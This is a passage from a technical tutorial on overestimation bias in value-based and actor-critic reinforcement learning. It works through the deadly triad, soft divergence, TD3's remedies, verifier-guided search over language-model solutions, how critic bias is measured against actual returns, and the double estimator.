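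Two of the six methods never did better than random behaviour. Another performed at a mediocre level, and its learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the highest possible return was 1. In the corridor calculation, a bias of 10 at γ = 0.98 would require an ε of about 0.31, and lower discount factors would require a larger ε. Either this network fitted its targets very badly or its errors were also growing in some other way.

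### When an estimate raises its own target

Updating a network's value estimate for one state can also change its estimates for similar states. These may include the next state, whose value is part of the target, so raising an estimate can raise its own target. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, this loop can push the estimates to infinity because bootstrapping methods typically have no fixed objective to minimise.

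Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain it with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised. There are two states, and the first leads to the second. All rewards are 0, and a single weight w determines both values, which are w and 2w. The correct weight is 0. If the algorithm updates only the first state, its target is γ × 2w, so

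w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

For any γ above 1/2, every update moves w further from 0. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update and is more than 100 times its original size after 50 updates. On-policy learning avoids this because it updates the second state several times for each update of the first, and these updates pull w back towards 0.

This example doesn't involve a maximum, and a negative w falls towards minus infinity as fast as a positive w rises towards infinity. The deadly triad can therefore amplify errors in either direction, and the maximum in Q-learning keeps introducing positive errors for it to amplify.

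To find out how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so all true values had to lie between −100 and 100, since 1/(1−0.99) = 100. They call any estimate outside that range *soft divergence*. The values a player can realistically reach are usually much smaller, so a run can overestimate heavily without showing soft divergence.

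Estimates often exceeded a million but typically fell back below 100, and none grew without bound. If the two-state example has a second adjustable parameter, its values also explode at first and then converge to 0.

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with the basic Q-learning target, in which the current network both selects and values the next action. It fell to 33% when a delayed copy selected the action and the current network still valued it. This change reduces maximization bias without freezing the values in the target, so the drop is good evidence that maximization bias contributes to the instability. Targets that took their values from the delayed copy were the most stable. In the original two-state example, however, a delayed copy only slows the divergence. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) proves convergence for several algorithms that otherwise diverge,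 but the proofs rely on a modified update of the copy and a penalty on large weights.

The other parts of the triad mattered too:

| Change to basic Q-learning | Runs with soft divergence before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps instead of 1 | 94% | 21% |
| Larger instead of small networks | 53% | 67% |
| Replay that strongly favours transitions with large errors, instead of uniform replay | 52% | 77% |

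Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, because they should behave more like tables. With Q-learning, larger networks were less stable, although they also played better. Runs with soft divergence generally scored worse, but some Q-learning runs with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the order of the actions was roughly right. The best single configuration used the basic Q-learning target with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

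A more specific loop can arise when an action earns a reward. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that a DQN-style network processes all states with shared layers and has a separate output for each action. Raising the value of a rewarded action in one state therefore also raises its value in the next, similar state. The maximum then tends to select that action again, which raises the target for the first state, and the loop repeats. If the two values rise together, the estimate approaches r/(1−γ), as if the agent would receive the reward r at every step forever.

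As evidence from the Atari game *Alien*, Chen, Wang and colleagues counted how often the greedy action in the next state was the same as the action just taken. The count was consistently high for a game with 18 actions, but repeating an action is often correct when the player moves along corridors, so the count alone does not show that the values were wrong. This loop also cannot by itself produce the estimates of over a million in the 2018 experiments, because the limit r/(1−γ) is 100 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99.

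### How slowly the bias fades in a table

A table has no such feedback between similar states, but its bias can still take a long time to fade. Döring and colleagues calculate how long in a simple task. A first action, "left", leads to a state with k further actions, whose rewards are all normal with the same mean and standard deviation σ. Every estimate starts at 0, the step size is one over the number of visits, and the robot explores the k actions sufficiently evenly. After N visits per action, the estimate for "left" is too high by at least

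γσ √(ln k) / √(πN ln 2)

on average. Since N visits to each of k actions take n = Nk episodes, this bound is of order σ√(k log k)/√n. The number of actions counts twice, because more actions mean a higher maximum and also fewer visits to each. With σ = 1, γ close to 1 and 1,000 episodes, the bound is 0.10 for 10 actions and 0.46 for 100.

The actual bias is larger. For 10 actions and 100 visits each, the highest average reward alone exceeds the true mean by 0.15. The estimate for "left" also averages all its past targets, including early ones from when the robot had hardly tried the k actions. Since the average of 1/√t over the first n episodes is about 2/√n, the estimate has roughly twice the bias of its latest target.

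Döring and colleagues also consider a two-sided version of the task, in which the bias can differ between the options. Suppose "left" leads to two actions with a mean reward of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and "right" leads to ten actions with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2. After the robot has tried each action N times, the highest average reward is typically about 0.1 + 0.56/√N on the left and −0.1 + 3.08/√N on the right. The right side, though worse, looks better on average until the robot has tried every action about 158 times.

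Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, examines whether positive errors last longer than negative ones. If the estimate for the best action is too low, another action's higher estimate can become the maximum, which limits how far the negative error spreads. A positive error on any action, even a poor one, can make that action's estimate the maximum and so enter the target. Lee derives separate upper bounds for the two kinds of error, relative to the optimal values. The bound for negative errors depends on a single optimal policy and shrinks at least as fast as the bound for positive errors, which must hold for every policy.

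One of Lee's examples has one state and two actions, both of which earn nothing and return to the same state, so all true values are 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the algorithm updates the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%. The first action's estimate starts at −20 and the second's at 1. The second estimate is higher, so it sets the target for both actions. On average, each update multiplies the second estimate by 1 − α × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 − 0.01α, while the first moves towards the positive target much faster. With α = 0.05, the first action's error rises from −20 to above 0 in about 69 updates, while the second's falls only from 1 to 0.97.

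Much of this contrast comes from how rarely the second action is updated. If the two frequencies were swapped, the errors would shrink at almost the same rate, the positive one by a factor of 1 − 0.09α per update and the negative one by at least 1 − 0.1α. Lee also cautions that the general result compares two upper bounds. A slower bound for positive errors does not prove that they fade more slowly in every task, or that the average error is positive. With a constant step size, both bounds include a random-noise term that never disappears.

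## How a trained policy exploits errors in its critic

In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) compared DDPG's value estimates with actual returns on two simulated locomotion tasks and found that the estimates were clearly too high. DDPG's targets contain no maximum, but the actor takes its place because training moves the actor towards actions that the critic overrates.

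### Climbing a partly false slope

Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, and only the first affects the true value, which rises by 1 per unit of that joint's movement. The critic has the correct slope for this joint but wrongly has a slope of 1 for each of the other six. Its steepest direction therefore moves all seven joints equally. One unit of movement in that direction raises the critic's output by √7, or about 2.65, but raises the true value by only 1/√7, or about 0.38, so six sevenths of the predicted gain is false.

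The result would be the same if some of the false slopes were negative, because the actor would move those joints the other way. An actor can therefore turn a false slope of either sign into an apparent gain, whereas taking a maximum favours positive errors.

### The argument in three inequalities

Fujimoto and colleagues compare two updates to the same policy π. One follows the critic Q and produces the policy π_approx. The other is a hypothetical update that follows the true action values q_π and produces π_true. Both change the actor's parameters by the same small distance α. All averages are over the states that π visits.

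The critic's gradient is the direction in which its output rises fastest. If α is small enough, no other step of the same length raises the output more, so

E[ Q(s, π_approx(s)) ] ≥ E[ Q(s, π_true(s)) ]

The same reasoning applies to the true values, with the two policies swapped:

E[ q_π(s, π_true(s)) ] ≥ E[ q_π(s, π_approx(s)) ]

The remaining inequality is an assumption, namely that the critic is not too low on average for the actions of π_true:

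E[ Q(s, π_true(s)) ] ≥ E[ q_π(s, π_true(s)) ]

Chaining the three together gives

E[ Q(s, π_approx(s)) ] ≥ E[ q_π(s, π_approx(s)) ]

so the critic's average value for the updated actor's actions is at least as high as their true value.

Real algorithms do not scale both gradients to the same length. Fujimoto and colleagues cover this case with a stricter assumption that the critic is exactly right on average along a short stretch in the direction of the true gradient. The robot arm meets this assumption because the critic has the right slope for the joint that matters and errs only in other directions.

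### What the argument does not prove

The result allows an overestimate of zero. If the critic's gradient points in the right direction, the two updates are the same and the first two inequalities become equalities. To a first approximation, the combined contribution of these inequalities is α(G + g)(1 − cos ω), where G and g are the lengths of the critic's gradient and the true gradient, and ω is the angle between them. If both gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, and α = 0.001, the contribution is 0.002. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the overestimate from a single update may be minimal. They worry that it builds up over many updates, which their argument does not cover.

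The assumption about the critic is also stronger than it looks, because it concerns the improved policy. Suppose the critic is exactly right for the current actions, and its gradient points in the right direction but is half as steep as the true one. A step that raises the true value by 0.1 then raises the critic's output by only 0.05, so the critic underestimates the improved policy's value.

Finally, q_π(s, π_approx(s)) is the value of taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy. The bias of interest is the difference between the critic's estimate and the value of following the new policy throughout. If the update improves later actions too, this second value is higher than the first, and the overestimate is smaller than the argument implies.

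### A false peak

Gradient steps also differ from a true maximum in that they are local. Consider a single state in which the true value of action a is −a², so the best action is 0. The critic is right except for a false peak at a = 1, with the shape of a normal curve, a height of 1.5 and a width (standard deviation) of 0.05:

Q(a) = −a² + 1.5 exp( −(a − 1)² / (2 × 0.05²) )

At a = 1, the critic's value is 0.5, while the true value is −1. A search over all actions would therefore return one very close to 1.

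An actor that starts at 0 stays there, because the peak is too narrow to affect the slope at that point. Small gradient steps lead to 0 from anywhere below about 0.86 and to the false peak from anywhere above it. This happens even from a = 2, where the actor moves in the right direction until it reaches the peak and stops. An actor can therefore miss errors that a maximum over all actions would find, but it can also get stuck on one.

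### How the errors feed each other

Once the actor is on the false peak, the critic's targets for earlier states contain 0.5 instead of −1. The critic then overestimates those states, and the actor changes its actions to reach them. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a loop in which a poor policy makes the value estimates diverge and inaccurate estimates make the policy worse.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" (Fujimoto et al., 2018) compared critics trained with a fixed policy and with a learning actor on Hopper, a locomotion task. The critics' target copies updated at different speeds, from τ = 0.01 to τ = 1, which means no delayed copy. With a fixed policy, the estimates settled at similar values at every speed, although they fluctuated more at τ = 1. When the actor kept learning from the critic, fast-updating targets made the estimates diverge. On this one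 task, the critic's errors led to divergence only when an actor was learning from it.

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, also attributed the bias to policies that exploit errors in the critic. They tested more than 60 actor-critic designs on 14 simulated robot tasks. Layer normalisation, a general technique that rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. It does not change the target formula or the actor's objective, so this result suggests that much of the exploitable error comes from how the network fits its data. Designs that overestimated more tended to perform worse, but this varied between tasks. Layer normalisation also performed very poorly on one of the two sets of tasks.

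### Fresh experience and fixed datasets

An actor that is still collecting data can reveal the critic's errors. When it takes action 1, it earns −1, and training on that experience lowers the false peak. Suppose each update shrinks the peak by 10% without changing its shape. After 4 updates, the critic's value at a = 1 is below 0, and a search over all actions would again choose a = 0. An actor that takes small gradient steps stays stuck at the peak until its height falls to about 0.16, which takes 22 updates. During that time, the inflated value keeps entering the targets for earlier states.

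*Offline* reinforcement learning lacks this correction because it trains on a fixed dataset. If the data include nothing near a = 1, the peak may remain however long training continues. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) explains that an algorithm may give unrealistically high values to actions that the data barely cover, and then prefer them to a good policy that the data cover well.

More data of the same kind may not help either. Che describes a proof by Wang and colleagues for tasks of H steps in which values are linear in d features. The number of samples needed can be of order (d/2)ᴴ, even if the features can represent the values of every policy and the data cover every direction in feature space. For 20 features and 10 steps, that is ten billion.

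The usual remedy is pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. When the values are stored in a table, the penalty for an action that appears N times in the data is roughly proportional to 1/√N. Suppose the penalty is exactly 1/√N, and the data contain 100 tries of a = 0 and one of a = 1. The estimate for a = 0 falls from 0 to −0.1 and the estimate for a = 1 from 0.5 to −0.5, so the policy chooses 0. With this penalty, the policy would also reject a rare action whose true value was 0.5. Che therefore compares the learned policy with the policy that the data cover rather than the optimal one.

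### Target policy smoothing

Fujimoto and colleagues built several remedies into an algorithm called Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient, or TD3, which also uses the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets. One remedy, *target policy smoothing*, adds noise to the next action inside the target:

r + γ Q′( s′, μ′(s′) + ε )

The noise ε is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipped to ±0.5. A false peak narrower than the noise has much less effect, because most of the noisy actions miss it.

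In the example, averaging a peak of width w over normal noise of standard deviation σ multiplies its height by w/√(w² + σ²). With w = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, this factor is 0.24, so the height falls from 1.5 to 0.36. Averaging also lowers −a² by σ² = 0.04 everywhere. The cut-off has little effect because only about 1% of the noise lies beyond it.

| | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | −1 |
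| Critic | 0 | 0.50 |
| Critic averaged over the noise | −0.04 | −0.68 |

The smoothed critic again prefers 0. It also has no second peak, so small gradient steps would lead to 0 from any starting point.

TD3, however, averages only in the target. The actor is still trained to maximize the unsmoothed critic, so an actor on the false peak stays there. Earlier states now receive an average value of −0.68 instead of 0.50, much closer to the true −1. Each target uses a single draw of noise, so the averaging happens over many updates, and about one draw in five lands within 0.05 of the peak.

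Smoothing is a disadvantage when a task requires precise actions. If the peak at a = 1 were genuine, its smoothed target would still be −0.68, and the policy would miss the best action. Fujimoto and colleagues emphasise that smoothing helps in tasks where small disturbances can cause failure, because it favours actions that still work when slightly altered.

### Delayed policy updates

Target policy smoothing deals with narrow errors, but a critic can also be wrong because its estimates do not yet match their targets. Fujimoto and colleagues show that these gaps add up along the future path, much as the excesses do in the corridor example.

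TD3 therefore updates the actor and the target copies only once for every two updates of the critics. This lets the critics' errors shrink before the next actor update, and it avoids repeated actor steps based on an almost unchanged critic. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to limit the accumulation of errors further. But they trained the critics only once per time step, so a much longer delay would have left the actor with too few updates.

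Delaying policy updates only helps with errors that the critic's data can correct. If the data include no experience near a = 1, extra critic updates may leave the false peak in place. In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests on four tasks, removing smoothing from TD3 lowered the average return on all four, while removing the delay lowered it on two.

### Search guided by a learned value model

A search can exploit a value model's errors even without training an actor. In recent work on mathematical reasoning, a language model writes several possible next steps of a solution, and a second model, the *verifier*, scores them. The search continues from the highest-scoring partial solutions and discards the rest. The verifier can be an *outcome value model*, which estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, much as a critic estimates a return, or a *process reward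 model*, which estimates whether the steps so far are correct.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared verifier-guided search with sampling complete solutions independently. They tested two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on school-level problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. The search kept b partial solutions at each step and generated eight continuations of each, ending with b complete solutions. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of these solutions was correct.

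With a single solution, search did better than independent sampling, and on GSM8K the process reward model raised coverage by over 20 percentage points. With 16 solutions it was behind independent sampling, and with 32 it was about 5 points behind. On MATH, search with the outcome value model fell behind at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32. Search did worse even though it generated roughly eight times as many steps for the same number of solutions.

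The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between search and independent sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH. For the last column, Yu and colleagues excluded the hardest problems (Level 5) from the training data.

| Verifier | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
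| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the outcome value model as the verifier and kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. In 77% to 89% of them, the search had at some point generated candidates that could still reach the right answer and then discarded all of them. These figures probably overstate the verifier's mistakes. On MATH, a candidate counted as promising if just one of 16 attempts to complete it gave the right answer, so a low score may have been justified. But a separate test of the first selection step also suggested that the verifier was at fault. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one promising candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping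 one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell.

These value models did not bootstrap. The outcome value model was trained on whether completed solutions were correct, and neither model changed during the search. The failures therefore came from selecting candidates by imperfect scores, without the feedback loop of actor-critic training.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) calculate how wide a search can be before it does harm. If correct paths have an average advantage of Δ and the scores have noise σ, the maximum useful width grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)². The highest error among wrong paths grows so slowly with the number of those paths that one more σ of advantage offsets a tenfold increase in them. They tested the theory on 5,975 questions with three 7-billion-parameter models. When they scored paths by perplexity, a measure of how improbable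 a text is under the language model, searching gave no benefit at any width.

The risk also compounds over the steps of a solution. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a lower bound on the chance that an unpromising candidate outranks every promising one, assuming independent normal errors. Suppose only one of 16 candidates is promising, and its true score is three standard deviations above the others. Another candidate then ranks first 13% of the time. A search that keeps only the top candidate has a 32% chance of keeping the promising one at all eight steps of an eight-step solution. With one promising candidate among 64, the failure rate per step rises to 27%. Generating more candidates usually produces more promising ones too, so a wider search can help or hurt.

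A verifier may also make similar errors on similar solutions, in which case a search can fill up with variations on one overrated solution. Joo and Klabjan address this by penalising sets of candidates that resemble each other. On 500 MATH problems, this raised accuracy by between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points over ordinary verifier-guided search, depending on the language model and the number of candidates. They also added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the verifier's scores on 100 problems. Ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, or about nine correct answers, while their method lost 1.4%, or about one. However, the paper gives two different noise-free accuracies for ordinary search on this sample, 71% and 76%, and only the first is consistent with the reported loss.

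Another approach is to avoid ranking candidates. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses scores to set the probability of accepting each proposed step. If the combined scores of two steps are 0.9 and 0.8, the first is only 1.125 times as likely to be accepted, so an inflated score gives a step little advantage. Raising the scores to the 20th power, the strongest setting tested, increases that ratio to about 10.5 and brings the method closer to choosing the maximum. After five rejections, the method picks one of the rejected steps at random, with better odds for higher scores. This happened in about 46% of steps even at the weakest setting. The method generates several solutions this way and chooses the answer by vote. Fadeeva and colleagues report higher average accuracy than with the search and voting methods they compared.

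## Measuring value bias against actual returns

Researchers can calculate the true values in the corridor or at the false peak, but not for an Atari game or a simulated walking robot. For those, they estimate the true values from *Monte Carlo returns*, the returns a policy obtains when it runs.

### The procedure

1. Fix the policy and the critic, so that neither changes during the measurement.
2. Choose a set of states and an action in each, usually the one the policy would take.
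3. Record the predicted value Q(s,a) of each pair.
4. Take the action and then follow the policy until the episode ends.
5. Compute the discounted return from each pair.
6. Subtract the return from the prediction and average the differences.

A single episode gives a return for every state-action pair it visits. These returns are quickest to compute backwards from the end, using G_t = r_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}. Suppose the rewards are 0, 2 and 10, and γ = 0.9. The return is 10 from the last step, 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the middle step, and 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 from the first step. If the critic predicted 12, 11 and 9, from first step to last, the differences (predicted minus actual) are 2.1, 0 and −1, which average about 0.37.

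One episode is rarely enough to measure a critic's bias, because returns vary. When the delivery robot drives to the storeroom for a heavy parcel, its return is 18 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 9. The average return over N episodes has a standard error of 9/√N. If the critic predicts 10, it takes 324 episodes before its bias of 1 is twice the standard error. Long episodes add less information than their length suggests, because the returns from neighbouring steps share most of their rewards.

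### DQN on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues ran DQN for 125,000 steps at regular points during training and averaged the highest action value in each state it visited:

(1/T) Σ_t max_a Q(S_t, a; θ), with T = 125,000

The printed formula has argmax instead of max, which must be a slip, since argmax would average the actions rather than their estimated values. After training, the best policy that DQN had learned was run for several episodes, and the discounted returns from every state visited were averaged. If the estimates were unbiased, their curve would end at this average.

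"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" describes Atari games as in some ways a best case for Q-learning, because the games were deterministic and the network was flexible. DQN still overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the estimates rose so far that the graphs needed a logarithmic scale, and the scores dropped when the overestimation began. In *Pong*, DQN slightly overestimated its returns but still played optimally.

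The timing in *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor* does not show which change caused the other, because a policy that gets worse for an unrelated reason also earns lower returns, which widens the gap. Double DQN provides better evidence. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed this variant to reduce maximization bias by changing only the target. Its training was much more stable in both games, and they concluded that overestimation, not the general instability of off-policy learning, had made DQN's training unstable.

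Their protocol is weak in these games because it compares the latest estimates with the returns of the best policy, which may be much better than the latest policy. If the final estimates average 50, the best policy earns 10 and the final policy earns 4, the graph shows a gap of 40, but the final estimates are too high by 46. Earlier in training, the gap between the curve and the line doesn't measure bias, because the estimates describe a policy that DQN later replaced.

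### DDPG on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues avoided this problem by running the current policy each time. They tracked DDPG over a million time steps on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking robots. At each measurement they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the replay buffer. DDPG's estimates were clearly too high. Lillicrap and colleagues had found no systematic bias in DDPG on simple tasks, so the bias measured on one task is a poor guide to the bias on another.

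Starting from stored states requires a simulator that can be reset to any of them, and a physical robot can't be reset this way. The stored states also come from older policies. Because the method compares two averages, it gives the mean bias but doesn't show how the errors differ between states.

### Every pair along the path

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, calculated a separate difference for each pair. They ran the current policy from random initial states, subtracted the return from the prediction at every step, and reported both the mean and the standard deviation of the differences. Returns change a great deal during training, so they divided each difference by the size of the average return:

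normalized bias = ( Q(s,a) − q_π(s,a) ) / | E[q_π] |

A bias of 5 is 50% of an average return of 10 but only 2.5% of an average return of 200. The ratio of bias to average return becomes unreliable when rewards and penalties nearly cancel, because the average return is then close to 0 and even a tiny bias produces a large ratio.

Nagarajan and colleagues used a similar method for Deep Double Q-learning on Atari. After every 250,000 training steps, they ran an evaluation phase of 125,000 steps and averaged the differences over all pairs from completed episodes. The agent picked a random action once in a thousand steps. This policy differs slightly from the greedy one that the estimates describe, but a purely greedy policy can get stuck. In *Breakout*, for example, the player must press "fire" to launch a new ball after losing a life, and a policy that always chooses another action then never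 scores again.

Leaving out unfinished episodes slightly favours short episodes, because the end of a phase is more likely to interrupt a long one. If every episode lasted the maximum of 27,000 steps, a phase would contain four complete episodes and 17,000 discarded steps of a fifth.

| Study | Where it measured | Policy that supplied the returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN, 2016 | States visited in phases of 125,000 steps | Best learned policy | Average estimate against average return |
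| TD3, 2018 | 10,000 states for estimates, 1,000 episodes from replayed states for returns | Current policy | Average estimate against average return |
| Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning, 2021 | Every pair in episodes from random initial states | Current policy | Mean and standard deviation of normalized bias |
| Deep Double Q-learning, 2025 | Every pair in completed episodes | Current policy with 0.1% random actions | Mean difference |

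### Time limits

Many simulated tasks have no natural end, so researchers stop each episode after a fixed number of steps. Suppose a robot would earn a reward of 1 at every step indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, the true value of each state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the episode stops after k more steps, the measured return includes only k rewards and equals 100(1 − γᵏ), which is too low by a fraction γᵏ of the true value.

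| Steps left before the cut-off | Share of the return lost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A perfect critic predicts 100 in all these states. With 100 steps left, the measured return is 63, so the critic appears to overestimate by 37. Averaged over a 1,000-step episode, the apparent bias is about 10.

This is a measurement error only if the limit is not part of the task. If the robot's work does end there, the true value is 63 and a prediction of 100 is too high.

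One way to handle returns cut short by a time limit is to leave the last 500 steps of each episode out of the average but still count their rewards in the returns from earlier steps. Another is to run the policy past the usual limit. Nagarajan and colleagues added the critic's own estimate for the final state, discounted by the number of steps needed to reach it. This hides part of any bias in the critic. If every estimate is too high by b, the corrected return k steps before the cut-off is too high by γᵏb, so the measured bias is b(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps left, that is 63% of the true bias.

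The effect on their results was probably small. In 37 of their 57 Atari games, the time limit never interrupted an evaluation episode, across well over a thousand training runs. When it did interrupt one, the added estimate was scaled down to less than 0.5% of its size for over 98% of the pairs in that episode. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents often survived until the limit without earning any reward, so stopping the episode made no difference to the measured bias.

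### Counting the same rewards on both sides

The measured return must use the same rewards that the critic learned to predict. Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to [−1, 1], so Nagarajan and colleagues also clipped the rewards in the measured returns. A game score is the wrong reference because it sums unclipped, undiscounted rewards.

An *entropy bonus* causes a less obvious mismatch. Some algorithms, such as Soft Actor-Critic or SAC, reward the policy for varying its actions. In the definition that Nauman and colleagues give, choosing action a in state s earns a bonus of −α log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability or density of that action and α sets the size of the bonus. The critic's value includes the bonuses for all later actions but not for the current one. The matching return is therefore

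G_t = r_{t+1} + γ( −α log π(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) + G_{t+1} )

Suppose the bonus averages 0.05 per step and γ = 0.99. Over an infinite horizon, the later bonuses add 0.05 × 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 4.95 to the value. If the measured return leaves them out, a perfect critic appears to overestimate by that amount. The density of a continuous action can also exceed 1, which makes the bonus negative, and a perfect critic then appears to underestimate.

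The alternative is to leave the entropy bonus out of both the value estimate and the measured return, which requires a critic trained to value the same policy without the bonus. Chen and colleagues built their algorithm on SAC and kept the bonus in the critic's target, but they do not say whether their measured returns included it, so the exact level of their reported bias is uncertain.

With several critics, the measured bias also depends on which value is taken as the prediction. If two critics predict 10 and 14 and the return is 11, their average is too high by 1, while the lower prediction is too low by 1. Chen et al. and Nagarajan et al. both used the average.

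### The choice of states

Bias can vary greatly between states. In the corridor example, the same estimates have a bias of 1.49 when measured only at 60 steps from the last action, but an average bias of 0.82 over every step of that path.

Measuring bias on states from the replay buffer gives yet another result. The critic trained on those states, so it may be more accurate there than in states the current policy has only just begun to reach. But the buffer can also include many states the current policy would never reach, and errors there may not affect its returns. Either choice is acceptable, but a comparison between algorithms should use the same one for all of them.

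### What an average can hide

A critic whose estimates are too high by 10 in half of the states and too low by 10 in the other half has a mean bias of 0. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider the standard deviation of the bias as important as its mean. Unlike a uniform shift, uneven errors can change how the critic ranks actions. In their tests, some rival methods had a mean bias closer to 0 but a wider spread, and learned more slowly.

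However, the spread reflects random variation in the returns as well as the critic's error. If the robot always picks the heavy parcel and the critic correctly predicts 9 for the drive, the differences are −9 and 9, so their standard deviation is 9 even though the critic has made no error. Averaging several returns from the same state and action reduces this variation. Nauman and colleagues averaged five, which would lower the standard deviation in this example to about 4.

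A robot can have a measured bias of exactly 0 at every step it takes and still rank its actions incorrectly. In the storeroom, the robot underestimated the return from taking the heavy parcel, so a greedy robot always takes the light one and receives exactly the 6 it predicted. The measured bias is 0 because it includes only the estimates for actions the robot takes, and the robot never takes the heavy parcel.

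To test the ranking, researchers have to restart from the same state, force a different first action each time, and then follow the policy. In this example, the heavy parcel would return 10 on average and the light one 6, the reverse of the critic's ranking. This takes many more runs than measuring only the chosen action, and with too few, researchers would repeat the robot's mistake of judging the heavy parcel on four tries.

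### A check that needs no extra runs

If no reward exceeds r_max, no return can exceed

r_max + γr_max + γ²r_max + … = r_max/(1 − γ)

as long as r_max is not negative. Any estimate above this limit must be too high. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, this is the limit of 100 that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues used to detect soft divergence. They tracked the largest absolute estimate during training, which can reveal a single extreme value that an average over thousands of states would hide.

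Knowing more about the task gives a tighter limit. If an episode really ends after at most T steps, the limit is r_max(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or 63 for T = 100 and γ = 0.99. In the corridor the limit is only 1, so the estimate of 3.19 at 300 steps must be too high. The general limit of 100 would not reveal this error, or show that an estimate of 90 is too high for a policy that earns 5.

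## Choosing an action with one estimate and valuing it with another

When the storeroom held two heavy parcels, each worth 10, and the robot tried each once, the higher result averaged 15. Suppose the robot tries each parcel twice, putting one result for each parcel in set A and the other in set B. It picks the parcel with the higher result in set A, choosing at random if they tie, but estimates that parcel's value from set B. Whichever parcel it picks, the result in set B is equally likely to be 20 or 0, so the estimate averages 10.

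### Why the double estimator cannot overestimate

This method is called the *double estimator*. Each option i has a true value μᵢ and two estimates, Aᵢ and Bᵢ. Let a* be the option with the highest Aᵢ. The double estimator uses B_a* as its estimate of the highest true value.

Assume that the B estimates are unbiased and independent of the A estimates. The fact that option i came first in set A then gives no information about the error in Bᵢ, so

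E[ B_a* | a* = i ] = μᵢ

Averaging over all the options that might come first gives

E[ B_a* ] = Σᵢ P(a* = i) μᵢ ≤ maxᵢ μᵢ

The sum is a weighted average of the true values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. It equals the highest only if a* is certain to be one of the best options, so any chance of picking a worse one makes the double estimator too low on average. Van Hasselt states this result for two unbiased sets, but the proof needs only set B to be unbiased. Errors in set A matter only because they make wrong choices more likely.

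The first step of the same proof fails for the ordinary maximum, because the option with the highest estimate in set A was probably overestimated there by chance.

The double estimator's average shortfall depends on the gap between the options. Suppose two options' true values differ by Δ, and an estimate of either value from all the data has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The double estimator splits the data in half, so each of its estimates has a standard deviation of √2, and the difference between the two options' estimates has a standard deviation of 2. It therefore picks the worse option with probability Φ(−Δ/2). Each such pick lowers the value by Δ, so the average shortfall is ΔΦ(−Δ/2).

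| Gap Δ | Bias of the maximum, all data | Bias of the double estimator, split data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.35 | −0.20 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.31 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

The double estimator has the smaller bias when the options are nearly tied, but the maximum does once the gap reaches about one standard deviation. The double estimator's shortfall is largest, at 0.34, when the gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, because a wrong choice is then fairly likely and loses a fair amount of value.

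### Double Q-learning, line by line

Van Hasselt turned the double estimator into a learning algorithm by keeping two tables of action values, Q_A and Q_B:

1. Set initial values for Q_A and Q_B, and start in some state s.
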